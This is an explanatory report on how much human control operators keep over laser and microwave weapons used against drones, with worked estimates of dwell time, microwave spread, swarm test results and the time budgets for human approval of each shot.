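# Human control of laser and microwave weapons that defend against drones and missiles

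## Directed energy defences and the question of human control

A directed energy weapon damages or disables its target with a beam of energy instead of a projectile. The two kinds used in air defence are high-energy lasers, which heat one spot on one target until a part fails, and high-power microwave weapons, which emit radio-frequency pulses that disrupt or destroy electronics, possibly in many targets at once. Armed forces are fielding or testing both to protect bases, ships and borders against small drones, and they hope that more powerful lasers will stop rockets and missiles. Software does much of the tracking and aiming, so it is not obvious which parts of an engagement a person still controls, or whether that person has enough time to exercise meaningful control.

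The United States has researched directed energy since the 1960s and deployed its first operational directed energy weapon in 2014, aboard the USS Ponce, according to *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons* (Sayler, DiMascio and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Congress. Some experts estimate that the Pentagon spent billions of dollars in between on programmes that never matured. Cheap drones revived interest in these weapons. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, described a surge of interest in several countries, "primarily for counter drone missions".

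### Why cheap drones favour a beam

The first attraction of laser weapons is their low cost per shot. Sampson (2026) points out in *‘Weaponized light’* that bringing down a drone can mean firing a missile worth millions of dollars at an aircraft worth a small fraction of that. Most current US lasers run on electricity, so a shot costs about as much as the power it draws. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on directed energy concludes that a defender could then spend much less per engagement than the attacker. Boyd (2024) adds in *What are high-energy laser weapons, and how do they work?* that a laser, unlike a missile battery with its limited stock, "can keep firing as long as it has power". The cost per shot excludes the price of the weapon and its upkeep, and Sayler and colleagues note that repairs typically require a specialized clean room.

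The US government has pushed hard for more of these weapons in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in April that the military needed hundreds of them, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In October the Pentagon chose four laser and microwave systems for a trial in homeland defence, according to Singsit (2026), in *Pentagon selects four directed-energy systems for counter-drone pilot*. In a November memo, Hegseth called small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time". He also told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Army lasers are already in use on the border with Mexico, where they destroyed 11 drones in ten days in late summer. The military says suspected drone activity in the Rio Grande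 Valley fell by about 75%, though officials told reporters that operators may have changed their routes, according to Ryan (2026), in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*.

A laser is a precise but rather slow weapon. Its spot on the target is several millimetres to several inches across, and the beam generally does not damage nearby objects. The beam must stay on that spot for a period called the dwell time before it damages the target. Sayler and colleagues put this at seconds, depending on the laser's power, with several seconds more to turn to the next target. One laser can therefore stop only a limited number of drones in a given period, which makes it vulnerable to a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive than the defence can handle one by one. Rain and fog weaken the beam, and it cannot reach anything behind a hill.

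A microwave weapon is less precise but covers a wider area. Its energy spreads out in a cone, and any unshielded electronics within the cone may fail, so some analysts think it is better suited to stopping a swarm. This spread also makes the weapon harder to use near other electronics. Sayler and colleagues warn that the pulses can disable friendly equipment and unshielded civilian equipment along with the target. The energy also weakens with distance, which limits the range, and an attacker can shield a drone against it.

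### One drone, six steps

Suppose a small drone is three kilometres from a base and flying towards it. Bringing it down involves six steps, known as the engagement chain: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Detection establishes whether an object is present. A radar receives echoes, and software separates those that need attention from clutter. With Firefly, a mobile laser that the US contractor KBR is supplying for the Pentagon's trial, the radar then sends a cue to a human operator, Sampson reports. In tracking, the software must determine whether successive measurements come from the same object and predict where that object will be next.

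Identification involves two questions that people easily confuse. The first is what the object is. Firefly's operator can zoom in with a camera to see whether the radar has found a bird, a plane or a drone. The second is whose it is and what it is doing there. A sharp picture may not help much with that, because a hobbyist, a smuggler, a hostile army and a friendly agency may all fly similar machines.

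Someone then decides whether to use a laser, a jammer, or a gun, or to hold off for now. The decision to permit force is called authorization. It may cover one target, a group of targets, or any target that meets set conditions. In the last case, a commander may have given permission hours before the drone took off. This is called pre-authorization, and it is the subject of much of the disagreement about these weapons.

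Firing a laser also requires choosing an aimpoint, the exact spot on the target where the beam is held, such as a propeller, an engine or a fuel tank. David Zoller Jr., a senior director at KBR, told Sampson that with Firefly a person decides "not just when to fire, but also where to fire". The system then takes over, following the drone and keeping the beam in place. A microwave crew instead has to choose a direction for the cone and consider what else is inside it.

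Assessment determines whether the drone is no longer a threat, needs more energy, or can be left while the weapon turns to another. The steps overlap. Tracking continues throughout, and a laser crew can assess while firing because damage builds up over seconds and someone can switch the beam off partway. If several drones come at once, the crew also has to rank them. Firefly engages one drone at a time, and Zoller would counter a swarm with several systems, each engaging the most imminent threat.

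### What "engages in milliseconds" can mean

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, a millionth of a second, so the beam reaches a drone three kilometres away in about ten microseconds. The drone can do nothing in that time. Damaging the drone takes longer. KBR officials said at a demonstration in August 2026 that a truck-mounted Firefly needs just a few seconds to down a small drone. If "a few" means three, the burn lasts about 300,000 times as long as the beam's flight.

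Identification and decision have no such typical figure. An operator may recognize a drone at a glance in daylight, or watch a grey speck for a minute and still not know who owns it. The operator may then make the decision by pressing a button, or a commander may have made it in an order signed the week before.

A statement that a weapon "engages in milliseconds" may be true of one step, such as a calculation or the arrival of the beam, but false of the engagement as a whole. A fast beam shortens only the firing step, and most of what a person has to judge comes before it. The beam's speed therefore does not establish that humans are too slow and the machine must decide, as enthusiasts may infer, or that human control has already gone, as critics may infer. The crew of a beam weapon even has some extra time to decide, because the crew of a slower interceptor would have to launch earlier to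 hit the drone at the same place.

The time that matters for human control runs from when a person knows enough to judge to the last moment when firing would still protect the base. There can be ample time for one slow drone over open desert. For a fast missile or the tenth drone in a swarm, there can be none, and the last chance to fire may even pass before the person knows enough to judge. The beam's travel at the speed of light has very little effect on this interval.

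### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role come from control engineering. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces them to a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In current military usage, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon applies force only on a human command. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while someone supervises and can stop an engagement. A person is "out of the loop" if the weapon selects and engages targets with no human input.

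Officials use these phrases to state policies that sometimes differ. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop so it could act "at the speed of relevance". A year later Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, told reporters that his office had no authority to take the human out of the loop.

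DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the terms, and he gives four reasons. The boundaries of "the loop" depend on who draws them. The phrase sets no minimum for the quality of human involvement. It draws attention away from what people did earlier, in design and planning. It also poorly describes how people and machines work together in complex systems. He illustrates the first reason with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is defined as driving the car, but on the loop if it is defined as keeping speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases.

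The example also applies fairly well to a laser. Firefly's operator is in the loop of the whole engagement, because the laser does not fire until that person authorises it. In the smaller loop that holds the beam on a propeller, the operator can at most watch. The second complaint seems the most serious for drone defence, because the label "in the loop" covers both an operator who studies the camera picture for a minute and one who presses the button because the screen turned red.

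The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons into three categories by who selects the target. Its formal definitions don't use the word "loop", though Pentagon officials may. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on autonomous weapons matches the categories to the loop labels as follows.

| US category | Meaning | Nearest label |
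|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Its intended use is to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | It can select and engage targets by itself, but its operator can step in and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs | On the loop |
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Out of the loop |

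The match is only rough, because the supervised category is part of the autonomous one, and a semi-autonomous weapon may leave a great deal to software, including the timing of the shot, as long as an operator has selected the target or specific group of targets. A laser is still semi-autonomous if an operator picks out five particular drones on a screen and lets it work through them. It becomes autonomous if the operator tells it to burn any small drone that enters a sector, because a general type of target does not count as a specific group.

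A weapon's hardware alone therefore does not determine its category. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone made by the US company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", and it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in use a person has had to approve each attack. The US categories are also under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rapid update of the directive, which alarmed Senator Gallego (2026), who asked what would protect commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

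### Two standards, and the people they protect

Two competing standards address how much human control is enough, a question that sorting weapons into categories leaves open. Meaningful human control, which many states and scholars favour, requires people to have real and not merely formal control over the use of force. The US standard, appropriate levels of human judgment, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise as much judgment as the weapon and the situation call for, and does not prescribe a single form of human involvement.

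Neither phrase has an agreed definition, as Just Security observes, and the American one is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment in this sense requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander who studies the airspace and then sets a laser to fire by itself at small drones for one night might well meet the US standard, but it is disputed whether that commander has meaningful control over a shot fired hours later.

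Both phrases come from a debate about machines that kill people, but a drone has nobody aboard, and shooting down the right one over an empty field destroys only a machine. The danger to people comes mostly from mistakes and side effects. A crew may mistake a passenger plane or a friendly drone for a hostile one. A laser beam that misses its target, or burns through it, continues in a straight line and can hit whatever is behind, such as a pilot's eyes. Microwaves spread out in a cone, which can include electronics the crew didn't mean to hit. A disabled drone falls on whatever is underneath, along with any explosive it carries. Holding fire can also lead to casualties if the drone is armed and there are people in the base.

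Two of these dangers became public in Texas in February 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped air traffic around El Paso for more than seven hours over the use of a laser near civilian aircraft. About two weeks later, military personnel near Fort Hancock shot down a drone they thought was a threat, but it belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. Ryan reports that the FAA has since tested the lasers with the military and found no increased risk to the flying public. That finding addresses the danger to passing aircraft better than it addresses the mistake at Fort Hancock, where personnel misjudged whose drone it was.

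## How lasers and microwaves stop a drone

A laser usually needs seconds to bring down a drone, but a single microwave pulse can last far less than a thousandth of a second. A laser crew can therefore decide to stop partway through firing, while a microwave crew must finish all its checks before it fires.

### How long a laser has to burn

The dwell time of a laser follows from an energy balance. Each square centimetre of the spot has to receive a certain amount of energy, and the rate at which energy arrives depends on the laser's power and on how much of the beam gets through the air:

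dwell time = (energy per area needed × spot area) ÷ (power × share transmitted by the air)

Suppose a 20-kilowatt laser fires at the same drone, three kilometres from the base. LOCUST, the laser in the Army's Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, has this power. Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* lists it alongside Army lasers of 50 and 300 kilowatts. If the spot is 5 centimetres across, it covers 19.6 square centimetres. If the drone fails after absorbing 2 kilojoules per square centimetre, the spot must absorb about 39 kilojoules. If the air transmits 80% of the beam, 16 kilojoules reach the drone each second, so the dwell time is about 2.5 seconds.

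These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies and the rest stay the same.

| Change to the example | Calculated dwell time |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.5 seconds |
| Haze cuts the share transmitted to 40% | 4.9 seconds |
| The beam wanders and heats a patch 8 cm across | 6.3 seconds |
| The material needs four times as much energy | 9.8 seconds |
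| The drone is 6 km away instead of 3 km | 12.3 seconds |
| The laser has 50 kW | 1.0 second |
| The laser has 300 kW | 0.16 seconds |

Distance has such a large effect because it both widens the laser spot and reduces the share of the beam that reaches the target. The smallest spot a mirror can focus widens in proportion to the distance. At 6 kilometres the spot is twice as wide as at 3 kilometres and covers four times the area. Only 64% of the beam gets through the air, compared with 80% at 3 kilometres. A larger mirror can focus the beam to a smaller spot. The manufacturer AV (AeroVironment) has delivered a version of its 20-kilowatt laser with a larger aperture, which it says makes the same laser more lethal, according to ASDNews' *AV Delivers JLTV-Mounted LOCUST Laser Weapon Systems* (2025).

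Air can distort a laser beam as well as absorb its light. Johnson, Ansley and colleagues (2023), in *Counter Directed Energy Weapons and the Defense of Naval Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, describe how pockets of warmer and cooler air act as weak lenses that bend the beam and break it up. A very powerful beam also heats the air it passes through, and the heated air spreads the beam. They associate this effect, called thermal blooming, with lasers above 100 kilowatts, so the last row of the table is probably too optimistic. In their model, a drone counted as destroyed if the laser needed less than five seconds. The laser needed almost 73 seconds against a large, high-flying surveillance drone in bad atmospheric conditions.

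Jitter, the small wandering of the beam on the target, matters because the energy has to build up in one place. The U.S. Navy explains that a beam drifting across a moving drone spreads its energy over a large area, so the system must continuously re-aim it. In the example, the heated patch grows from 5 to 8 centimetres wide if the beam strays by 1.5 centimetres to each side. At three kilometres, a 1.5-centimetre drift is an angle of about 0.0003 degrees, which is far too small for a person to correct by hand.

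Melting a cubic centimetre of aluminium takes about 2.8 kilojoules, and melting the same volume of polyamide, a hard plastic found in small drones, takes about 0.7 kilojoules, hence the fourfold difference in the table. These figures come from *The new laser weapons* (2024) by Karr and Trebes, who both used to direct the Pentagon's work on directed energy. The 2 kilojoules assumed above would melt through nearly 3 centimetres of polyamide if no energy were lost. But the surface reflects some of the light and some heat leaks into the surrounding material, so Karr and Trebes double their own estimate to allow for these losses.

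They also consider a harder target, an aluminium shell 1 centimetre thick and 20 kilometres away. At that distance, a laser with a half-metre aperture would make a spot about 12 centimetres wide and would need about 550 kilojoules to melt a hole of that size. They estimate that a 300-kilowatt laser could do it in about 2.5 seconds. This is longer than the 1.8 seconds given by simple division, because even the best lasers put only about two thirds of their power into the central spot. A 20-kilowatt laser with the same mirror would need 15 times as long, nearly 40 seconds, which helps to explain why the lasers now used against small drones are not expected to stop missiles at that distance.

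### What tests have measured

Published tests mostly show longer dwell times than the example. In Popular Science's *What it's like to fire Raytheon's powerful anti-drone laser*, the reporter Kelsey Atherton used a 10-kilowatt laser against small commercial quadcopters in New Mexico. A clean shot into the hull and electronics brought one down in 8 to 10 seconds. Atherton aimed at a rotor instead, and the arm took 15 seconds to melt. With 10 kilowatts and everything else unchanged, the formula gives 4.9 seconds. Atherton does not give the distances or the spot size, so it is impossible to tell which assumption made the estimate too short, but an unsteady hold on a thin rotor arm could easily explain much of the gap.

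Other general figures are similar. The British laser DragonFire typically has to stay on the same spot for around ten seconds, according to the Royal Navy's *Laser downs drones in successful trial of possible future naval weapon* (2024). Mobility Engineering Technology's *Counter-Directed Energy Weapons* reports that a US Naval Postgraduate School study used five to ten seconds per target as a rule of thumb for physically destroying a drone. Manufacturers give shorter times. An AV representative told Task & Purpose that the newest LOCUST can kill drones in "single-digit seconds or less", depending on range and material. This is plausible for a thin plastic drone at close range. Five to ten seconds seems the better figure for planning how much time a crew has with lasers of this class, with 2.5 seconds as the figure for favorable conditions.

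### What a microwave pulse does

A microwave weapon can stop a drone without heating its body, by creating voltages inside it that the circuits were not built for. Karr and Trebes describe two ways for the energy to get in. It can enter by the "front door", through an antenna that picks up the signal and carries it to a sensitive amplifier, or by the "back door", through gaps, cracks and power feeds.

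Stopping a drone with microwaves takes high power but little energy. Karr and Trebes report that the most mature microwave sources reach 5 gigawatts. If such a source fired for 100 nanoseconds (an assumed figure, since many details of these weapons are secret), it would emit 500 joules. The 20-kilowatt laser emits the same energy in a fortieth of a second, which would barely warm the drone's shell. The microwave pulse works because the source emits that energy in a ten-millionth of a second. A longer pulse at the same power carries more energy and gives a circuit more time to overheat, but a short pulse can still upset a processor.

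Some weapons fire one pulse at a time, and others fire a train of pulses or transmit continuously. A train gives the weapon several chances to cause a fault, and the pulses together can do damage that one pulse would not. It also lets the crew sweep the beam across a group of drones. The US Air Force's THOR turns its antenna mechanically to do this. Leonidas, made by the US company Epirus, has a flat panel of many small transmitters and steers its beam electronically.

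The width of the beam affects how many drones it can cover and how far it can reach. A cone 10 degrees wide is about 87 metres across at 500 metres and 175 metres across at one kilometre. At one kilometre, the same power is spread over four times the area, so each square metre receives a quarter as much. To double its range against the same drone, a weapon needs four times the power or a narrower beam, unless its designers find a signal that works at lower strength. A narrower beam covers fewer drones at once.

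The effects of microwaves range from brief disruption to permanent damage. ASME's *High-Powered Microwaves Knock Drones from the Sky* notes that operators can adjust the signal to jam a device or destroy its electronics. A disrupted flight computer may restart within seconds, but a quadcopter falling from 100 metres hits the ground in less than five, so brief disruption is often enough to bring it down. The difference matters much more for a friendly radio or radar in the beam, which may need only a restart after disruption but a replacement after permanent damage. A crew watching drones fall cannot easily tell whether it has disrupted their electronics or destroyed them.

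### Tests against swarms

The most detailed public account of a swarm test concerns Leonidas. Epirus (2025) flew 61 drones in five scenarios at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on 26 August 2025, in front of US officials and representatives of nine allied countries, and reported that the weapon disabled all of them. In the first scenario, two groups of three drones approached from opposite sides, and Leonidas disabled one group and then the other. In the second, two drones flew close together, and the weapon disabled the one an audience member chose without affecting the other. In the third, it brought down a single drone inside a safe zone marked out in advance, and in the fourth, it brought down three drones at different distances simultaneously. In the last, it brought down 49 quadcopters with one pulse. Axios, the only news organisation present, confirmed in *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone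 swarm in seconds* (2025) that all 49 fell at once.

This is good evidence that one pulse can stop dozens of small drones in favourable conditions, but weaker evidence about an attack, because Epirus designed the event, flew it within the limits of the site, arranged it for spectators and has not published the distances. The selective shot is the most interesting result for human control because it suggests that a microwave beam need not hit everything near the target. The closer together the two drones were, the stronger that evidence is.

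Reports of other tests give fewer details. *AFRL conducts swarm technology demonstration* (Rogers), the Air Force Research Laboratory's account of THOR, mentions a wide beam and "near continuous firing", so THOR evidently used many pulses on its swarm. British soldiers took down two swarms in a single engagement at a range in west Wales, according to Defence Equipment & Support's *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*. The government announced that result in April 2025 (Ruitenberg, 2025, *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*). A US Army prototype based on Leonidas stopped a smaller swarm in June 2026 while Defense Secretary Hegseth was visiting the range (Scoles, 2026, *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*). The largest swarm reported so far was the 51 drones disabled by a Turkish weapon, EJDERHA. Hürriyet Daily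 News' *ASELSAN says EJDERHA disables 51 drones at once* adds that the weapon also stopped two cable-controlled drones about a kilometre away. A jammer that attacks the radio link would not have affected those two.

| Weapon | Test | Drones stopped | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonidas | Indiana, August 2025 | 61 of 61, including 49 with one pulse | Epirus, the maker; Axios saw the swarm shot |
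| THOR | New Mexico, April 2023 | "Numerous", with no figure given | Rogers, for the Air Force laboratory |
| British radio-frequency weapon | Wales, announced April 2025 | Two swarms in one engagement; over 100 drones in all trials | Defence Equipment & Support, part of the defence ministry |
| Army prototype based on Leonidas | New Mexico, June 2026 | 12 of 12 | Scoles, a journalist |
| Ejderha | Turkey, November 2026 | 51 at once | ASELSAN, the maker, through Hürriyet Daily News |

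Weapon makers and the armed forces that sponsor them have an interest in publishing successes. The Pentagon's counter-drone office earlier tested weapons from Epirus, Leonardo DRS and Raytheon at Yuma, Arizona, and the companies had "varying degrees of success", according to Defense Daily's *In Recent DoD Counter-Drone Demo With HPM Systems*. Mixed results like these seem more realistic to expect than repeated perfect scores.

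### Breaking off a shot

Atherton had to hold the trigger down for the whole burn. Letting go would have ended it, and the drone might well have flown on. In the worked example, a crew that stops after one second has delivered 16 of the 39 kilojoules needed, and the light still on its way to the drone carries only about 0.2 joules. For practical purposes, a laser shot ends when the crew stops firing. A crew that sees a friendly marking on the camera picture two seconds into a ten-second burn can still save the aircraft by stopping.

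Some parts of a drone fail much sooner than others. Karr and Trebes note that pulses of a few thousandths of a joule can damage an infrared sensor and that a laser of about one watt can dazzle one. A laser may therefore disable a drone's camera in the first instant and leave its wings intact, even if the crew stops firing almost at once.

Rising laser power is the more important limit on a crew's ability to stop a shot partway. A long burn is a weakness for the defender, and engineers are working to shorten it. The drone in the example fails after one second at 50 kilowatts, but after only 0.16 seconds at 300 kilowatts, which is faster than most people can react to even a simple signal. Lasers of that power are meant for tougher and more distant targets, where the burn would again take seconds. But a crew that used one against a small drone nearby would have no real chance to stop partway.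 Whether a crew can break off a shot depends on the laser, the target and the distance, so a policy that assumed every laser allows it would be a mistake.

Nobody can stop a microwave pulse partway through, because a person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react, about 2.5 million times as long as the 100-nanosecond pulse assumed above. The crew can stop a train of pulses, but anything the first pulses disabled stays disabled. In the Indiana test, one decision to fire covered 49 aircraft. If one of them had been a friendly drone, the crew would have needed to know that before firing and to point or shape the beam to spare it. A laser crew would have had to fire at the 49 drones one at a time and could have stopped during any shot, though it might well have run out of time.

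A shot can't be recalled, but its effect can still be reversible. If a microwave pulse disrupts a friendly radio without damaging it, someone can switch the radio on again. This helps with equipment on the ground, but much less with anything in the air, which may crash before it can be restarted.

### What lies behind the target

A laser beam spreads out after it passes the drone. If the 20-kilowatt laser has a mirror 30 centimetres wide and focuses on the drone at three kilometres, the beam widens beyond that point at the same rate at which it narrowed. It is about 2.7 metres across at 30 kilometres from the laser. If the air is equally hazy all the way, it has removed roughly 90% of the light by then. The remaining light is a little over a third as intense as full sunlight, which is too weak to burn a hole in an aeroplane.

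Eyes are much more vulnerable than aluminium because the lens focuses a nearly parallel beam onto a tiny spot on the retina. Most of these lasers have a wavelength of about one thousandth of a millimetre, which people cannot see, so a pilot would not blink or look away. Johnson and colleagues warn that high-energy lasers can blind pilots temporarily or, with enough exposure, permanently. International law bans lasers designed to blind people, but an accidental exposure would injure a pilot just as badly. Before firing, some systems light up the drone with a weaker laser to help with aiming. Atherton reports that this illuminator can also harm eyes and has its own safety switch.

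Satellites are a similar case. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, the beam in the example would be some 50 metres wide and too faint to harm a satellite's body. But a camera pointed at the ground uses a large lens to focus light on a sensor, and Johnson and colleagues list satellites among the targets whose sensors a laser can dazzle or blind.

The simplest protection is to have solid ground behind the target. The laser that Atherton fired was programmed not to fire if it was aimed above a line along the horizon or outside set zones, so the target drone's pilot first had to bring the drone down in front of a hillside. In 2022, British engineers also kept all of DragonFire's effects inside a test range, at distances of up to 3.4 kilometres, according to Dstl's *Laser power moves a step closer for UK defence* (2022). DragonFire has since shot down drones above the horizon, a first for Britain,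 according to Defence Equipment & Support's *Boost for Armed Forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones*. In a real attack, a drone will often have only sky behind it, and the crew then has to know what else is up there.

The US military and the FAA tested that situation at White Sands, New Mexico, on 7 and 8 March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test in the American desert* (2026) describes two main parts. In one, testers fired the Army's laser at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 on the ground for up to eight seconds, at the laser's maximum effective range. Officials reported no structural damage. In the other, aircraft flew behind simulated targets to test a safety interlock, which automatically blocks or cuts off firing. The interlock responds to the signal airliners use to broadcast their position, and officials said that, at several ranges,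 it prevented the operator from firing.

The most convincing demonstration of the interlock was unplanned. The system suddenly shut down while the laser was tracking a target without firing. The testers eventually found that an airliner many miles away, on its way to Albuquerque, had come within one degree of the line of aim. One degree spans about 50 metres at a drone three kilometres away, but 1.7 kilometres at a distance of 100 kilometres. The laser could not have reached that airliner. An interlock this cautious protects passengers well, but near a busy airport it may also stop the crew from firing at a drone that is a real threat.

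The FAA found no increased risk to the flying public in April, when the two agencies signed a safety agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). They have released neither the agreement nor the test results. The fuselage test supports the finding for an airliner's structure. For pilots' eyes, Army Technology reports only that the test "informed analysis of aircrew eye safety". The interlock can also do little to protect an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position, unless another sensor detects it. Colonel Scott McLellan, of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told DefenseScoop that the trials included "unknown aircraft", but did not explain how the system recognised them.

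Microwaves that pass the drone weaken quickly, though clouds and rain block them less than they block a laser. In the cone described earlier, a receiver one kilometre away gets a quarter of the power density that hits a drone at 500 metres. Whether that disturbs the receiver depends on its shielding and on how closely its working frequency matches the weapon's. Johnson and colleagues list radars and communication systems among the equipment at risk when the frequencies match, and a base under attack depends on both. A hillside behind the drone offers less protection against microwaves than against a laser, because much of the friendly equipment may stand in front of the hill, inside the cone.

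## How much time an attack leaves for a decision

Defeating a swarm of small drones may one day require faster decisions than one person can make, according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021). The article covers Colonel Pelini's briefing to reporters. Whether a swarm really is too fast for a person depends on how far away the defenders detect it, how fast it flies and how long each step of the engagement takes. A time budget brings these figures together:

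time available = (detection range − last safe range) ÷ speed

time used = identify + authorize + aim + fire + assess, repeated for each target

The last safe range is the shortest distance at which stopping the target still protects the base. It is more than zero because a disabled drone keeps moving. A drone that fails at a height of 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds to fall, and at 40 metres per second it could travel 180 metres in that time.

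### A group of drones two kilometres away

Suppose a group of drones flies straight at a base at 40 metres per second. The radar detects them at 2 kilometres, and the defenders must stop them before they come within 300 metres. The drones cover those 1,700 metres in 42.5 seconds. The laser can reach them from the start and needs 5 seconds to turn to each drone, burn it and check the result. If it fires without waiting for human approval, it stops eight drones in 40 seconds.

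If an operator has to spend 3 seconds identifying and approving each drone while the laser waits, each drone takes 8 seconds and the laser stops only five. It is idle for 15 of the 40 seconds this takes.

The operator can avoid most of this loss by approving the next target while the beam is still on the current one. Only the first approval then delays the laser, so stopping seven drones takes 3 + 7 × 5 = 38 seconds. The eighth would take until 43 seconds, half a second too late. A person still decides about every drone separately, but the laser stops only one fewer drone than it would without these decisions, instead of three fewer. The operator could spend 7.5 seconds on the first drone and 5 on each of the others, and the laser would still stop seven.

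When the decision on the next drone overlaps with the current burn, the operator is not watching the burn and may miss a friendly marking that would be a reason to stop it. The approval is also slightly out of date by the time the laser acts on it, since a drone covers 200 metres in 5 seconds. A second crew member could watch the burn, if the unit has one to spare.

How much the defense loses by waiting for a person's approval depends heavily on the speed of the laser. The table changes only the time the laser needs and keeps the 42.5 seconds and the 3-second approval fixed.

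| Laser's time per drone | Drones stopped with no approval | Laser waits for each approval | Approval overlaps with firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 seconds | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 seconds | 14 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 second | 42 | 10 | 13 |

The 10-second row is probably closest to lasers of 10 or 20 kilowatts, which often need five to ten seconds for the burn alone. Waiting for a person's approval means such a laser stops one fewer drone, and overlapping does not recover that loss. Some lasers may already be faster. A laser from the Australian company EOS disabled small drones at a rate of 20 a minute, or one every 3 seconds, from more than a kilometre away, according to Shephard Media's *Laser precision the key to countering the rising UAS threat*. At that speed, making the laser wait halves the number of drones it stops, and overlapping recovers almost all of the loss. At 1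 second per drone, the operator is slower than the laser, so the laser will sit idle between shots however the one-by-one approvals are arranged.

### How quickly a person can judge

The 3 seconds for an approval need some justification. A person's fastest response is to press a button when something appears, which took 1,469 adults a mean of 0.23 seconds in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015). Choosing between two buttons takes longer. In the same team's *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), 1,466 adults pressed one button for a blue P and another for letters of a different colour or shape. They took 0.55 seconds on average and pressed the wrong button about 6.5% of the time. They were slower to respond to other letters that shared the P's colour or shape.

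These people were ready, knew exactly what to look for and had nothing at stake. An operator judging an aircraft has to combine several facts. In the simulated air-defence task in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, participants checked an aircraft's origin, its altitude, its response to an electronic identification signal, its military emissions and whether it carried weapons. Checking all five would take nearly 3 seconds at about half a second each.

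An experiment with radar displays suggests that this is close to the minimum. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Intuitive Design of Target Search Tasks*, showed 60 volunteers at a Chinese air force university a screen of aircraft and missile icons, then asked whether a particular icon had been on it. For one group, the amount of each icon that was filled in showed its threat level. After viewing the screen for 2 seconds, that group was right about threat level only 54.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing, although it was right about speed 98% of the time. After 6 seconds, accuracy was close to 100%. The researchers advise allowing at least 4 seconds for a single task. The experiment tested memory rather than a decision to fire, but it shows that a badly chosen symbol can greatly reduce accuracy when viewing time is short.

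Qu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had to combine complex information took 20.5 seconds when they analysed it consciously and 1.53 seconds when they answered by intuition. Three seconds therefore seems reasonable for a trained operator with a familiar kind of target and the relevant facts on one clear display, but it is much too short for working out what an unfamiliar aircraft is doing. If the operator needed 20 seconds for each drone in the example, the laser would stop one, with or without overlapping. If the operator made a single 20-second decision about the whole group, the laser would have time to stop four.

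Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. It relies partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, who need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and keep improving until about seven. The proposal exempts defences against incoming munitions, on the ground that physics sets their timing. The exemption would hardly be needed against the drones in the example. The laser would still stop seven drones if each five-second pause ran during the previous burn, but would stop four if it stood idle during the pauses.

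An operator with more time does not always learn more, however. *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions* discusses research with simulated ships in which people found it hard to detect hostile intent from movement alone, especially when the movements were noisy. An operator who watches a dot on a radar screen for another ten seconds may learn nothing more about who sent it.

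### Hills, swarms and extra beams

Late detection does far more harm than a 3-second approval. If a hill hides the drones until they are 1 kilometre away, the defenders have 17.5 seconds instead of 42.5. Without approvals, the laser can stop three drones in that time. With an approval for each, it can stop only two, even if the operator approves the next target while the laser is firing. A drone that first appears at 600 metres leaves 7.5 seconds. The laser could stop it in 5, but an approval brings the total to 8. Removing the operator would save the base in this case, but so would a second sensor on top of the hill, which could restore the lost 35 seconds.

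The laser stops the same number of drones when the swarm is larger, so more get through. In a swarm of 20, 12 drones would get past a laser that fired without human approval, and 13 would get past one whose operator approved the next target while the laser was still firing at the current one. Removing the operator would therefore stop only one more drone. To stop the rest, the base needs more weapons or a different kind of weapon.

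In *Counter-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Study*, Taylor (2021) simulated a ship with a 100-kilowatt laser defending itself against drones that approached from 4 kilometres away at 75 metres per second. The laser took an average of 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per drone and spent most of that time turning. No human decision slowed the laser, because the simulation skipped identification and gave the ship the exact position of every drone. The ship survived 50 drones in all three realistic formations and 100 drones in two of them. It did not survive 100 drones flying in a wide line, which made the laser turn further between targets, or 200 drones in any formation.

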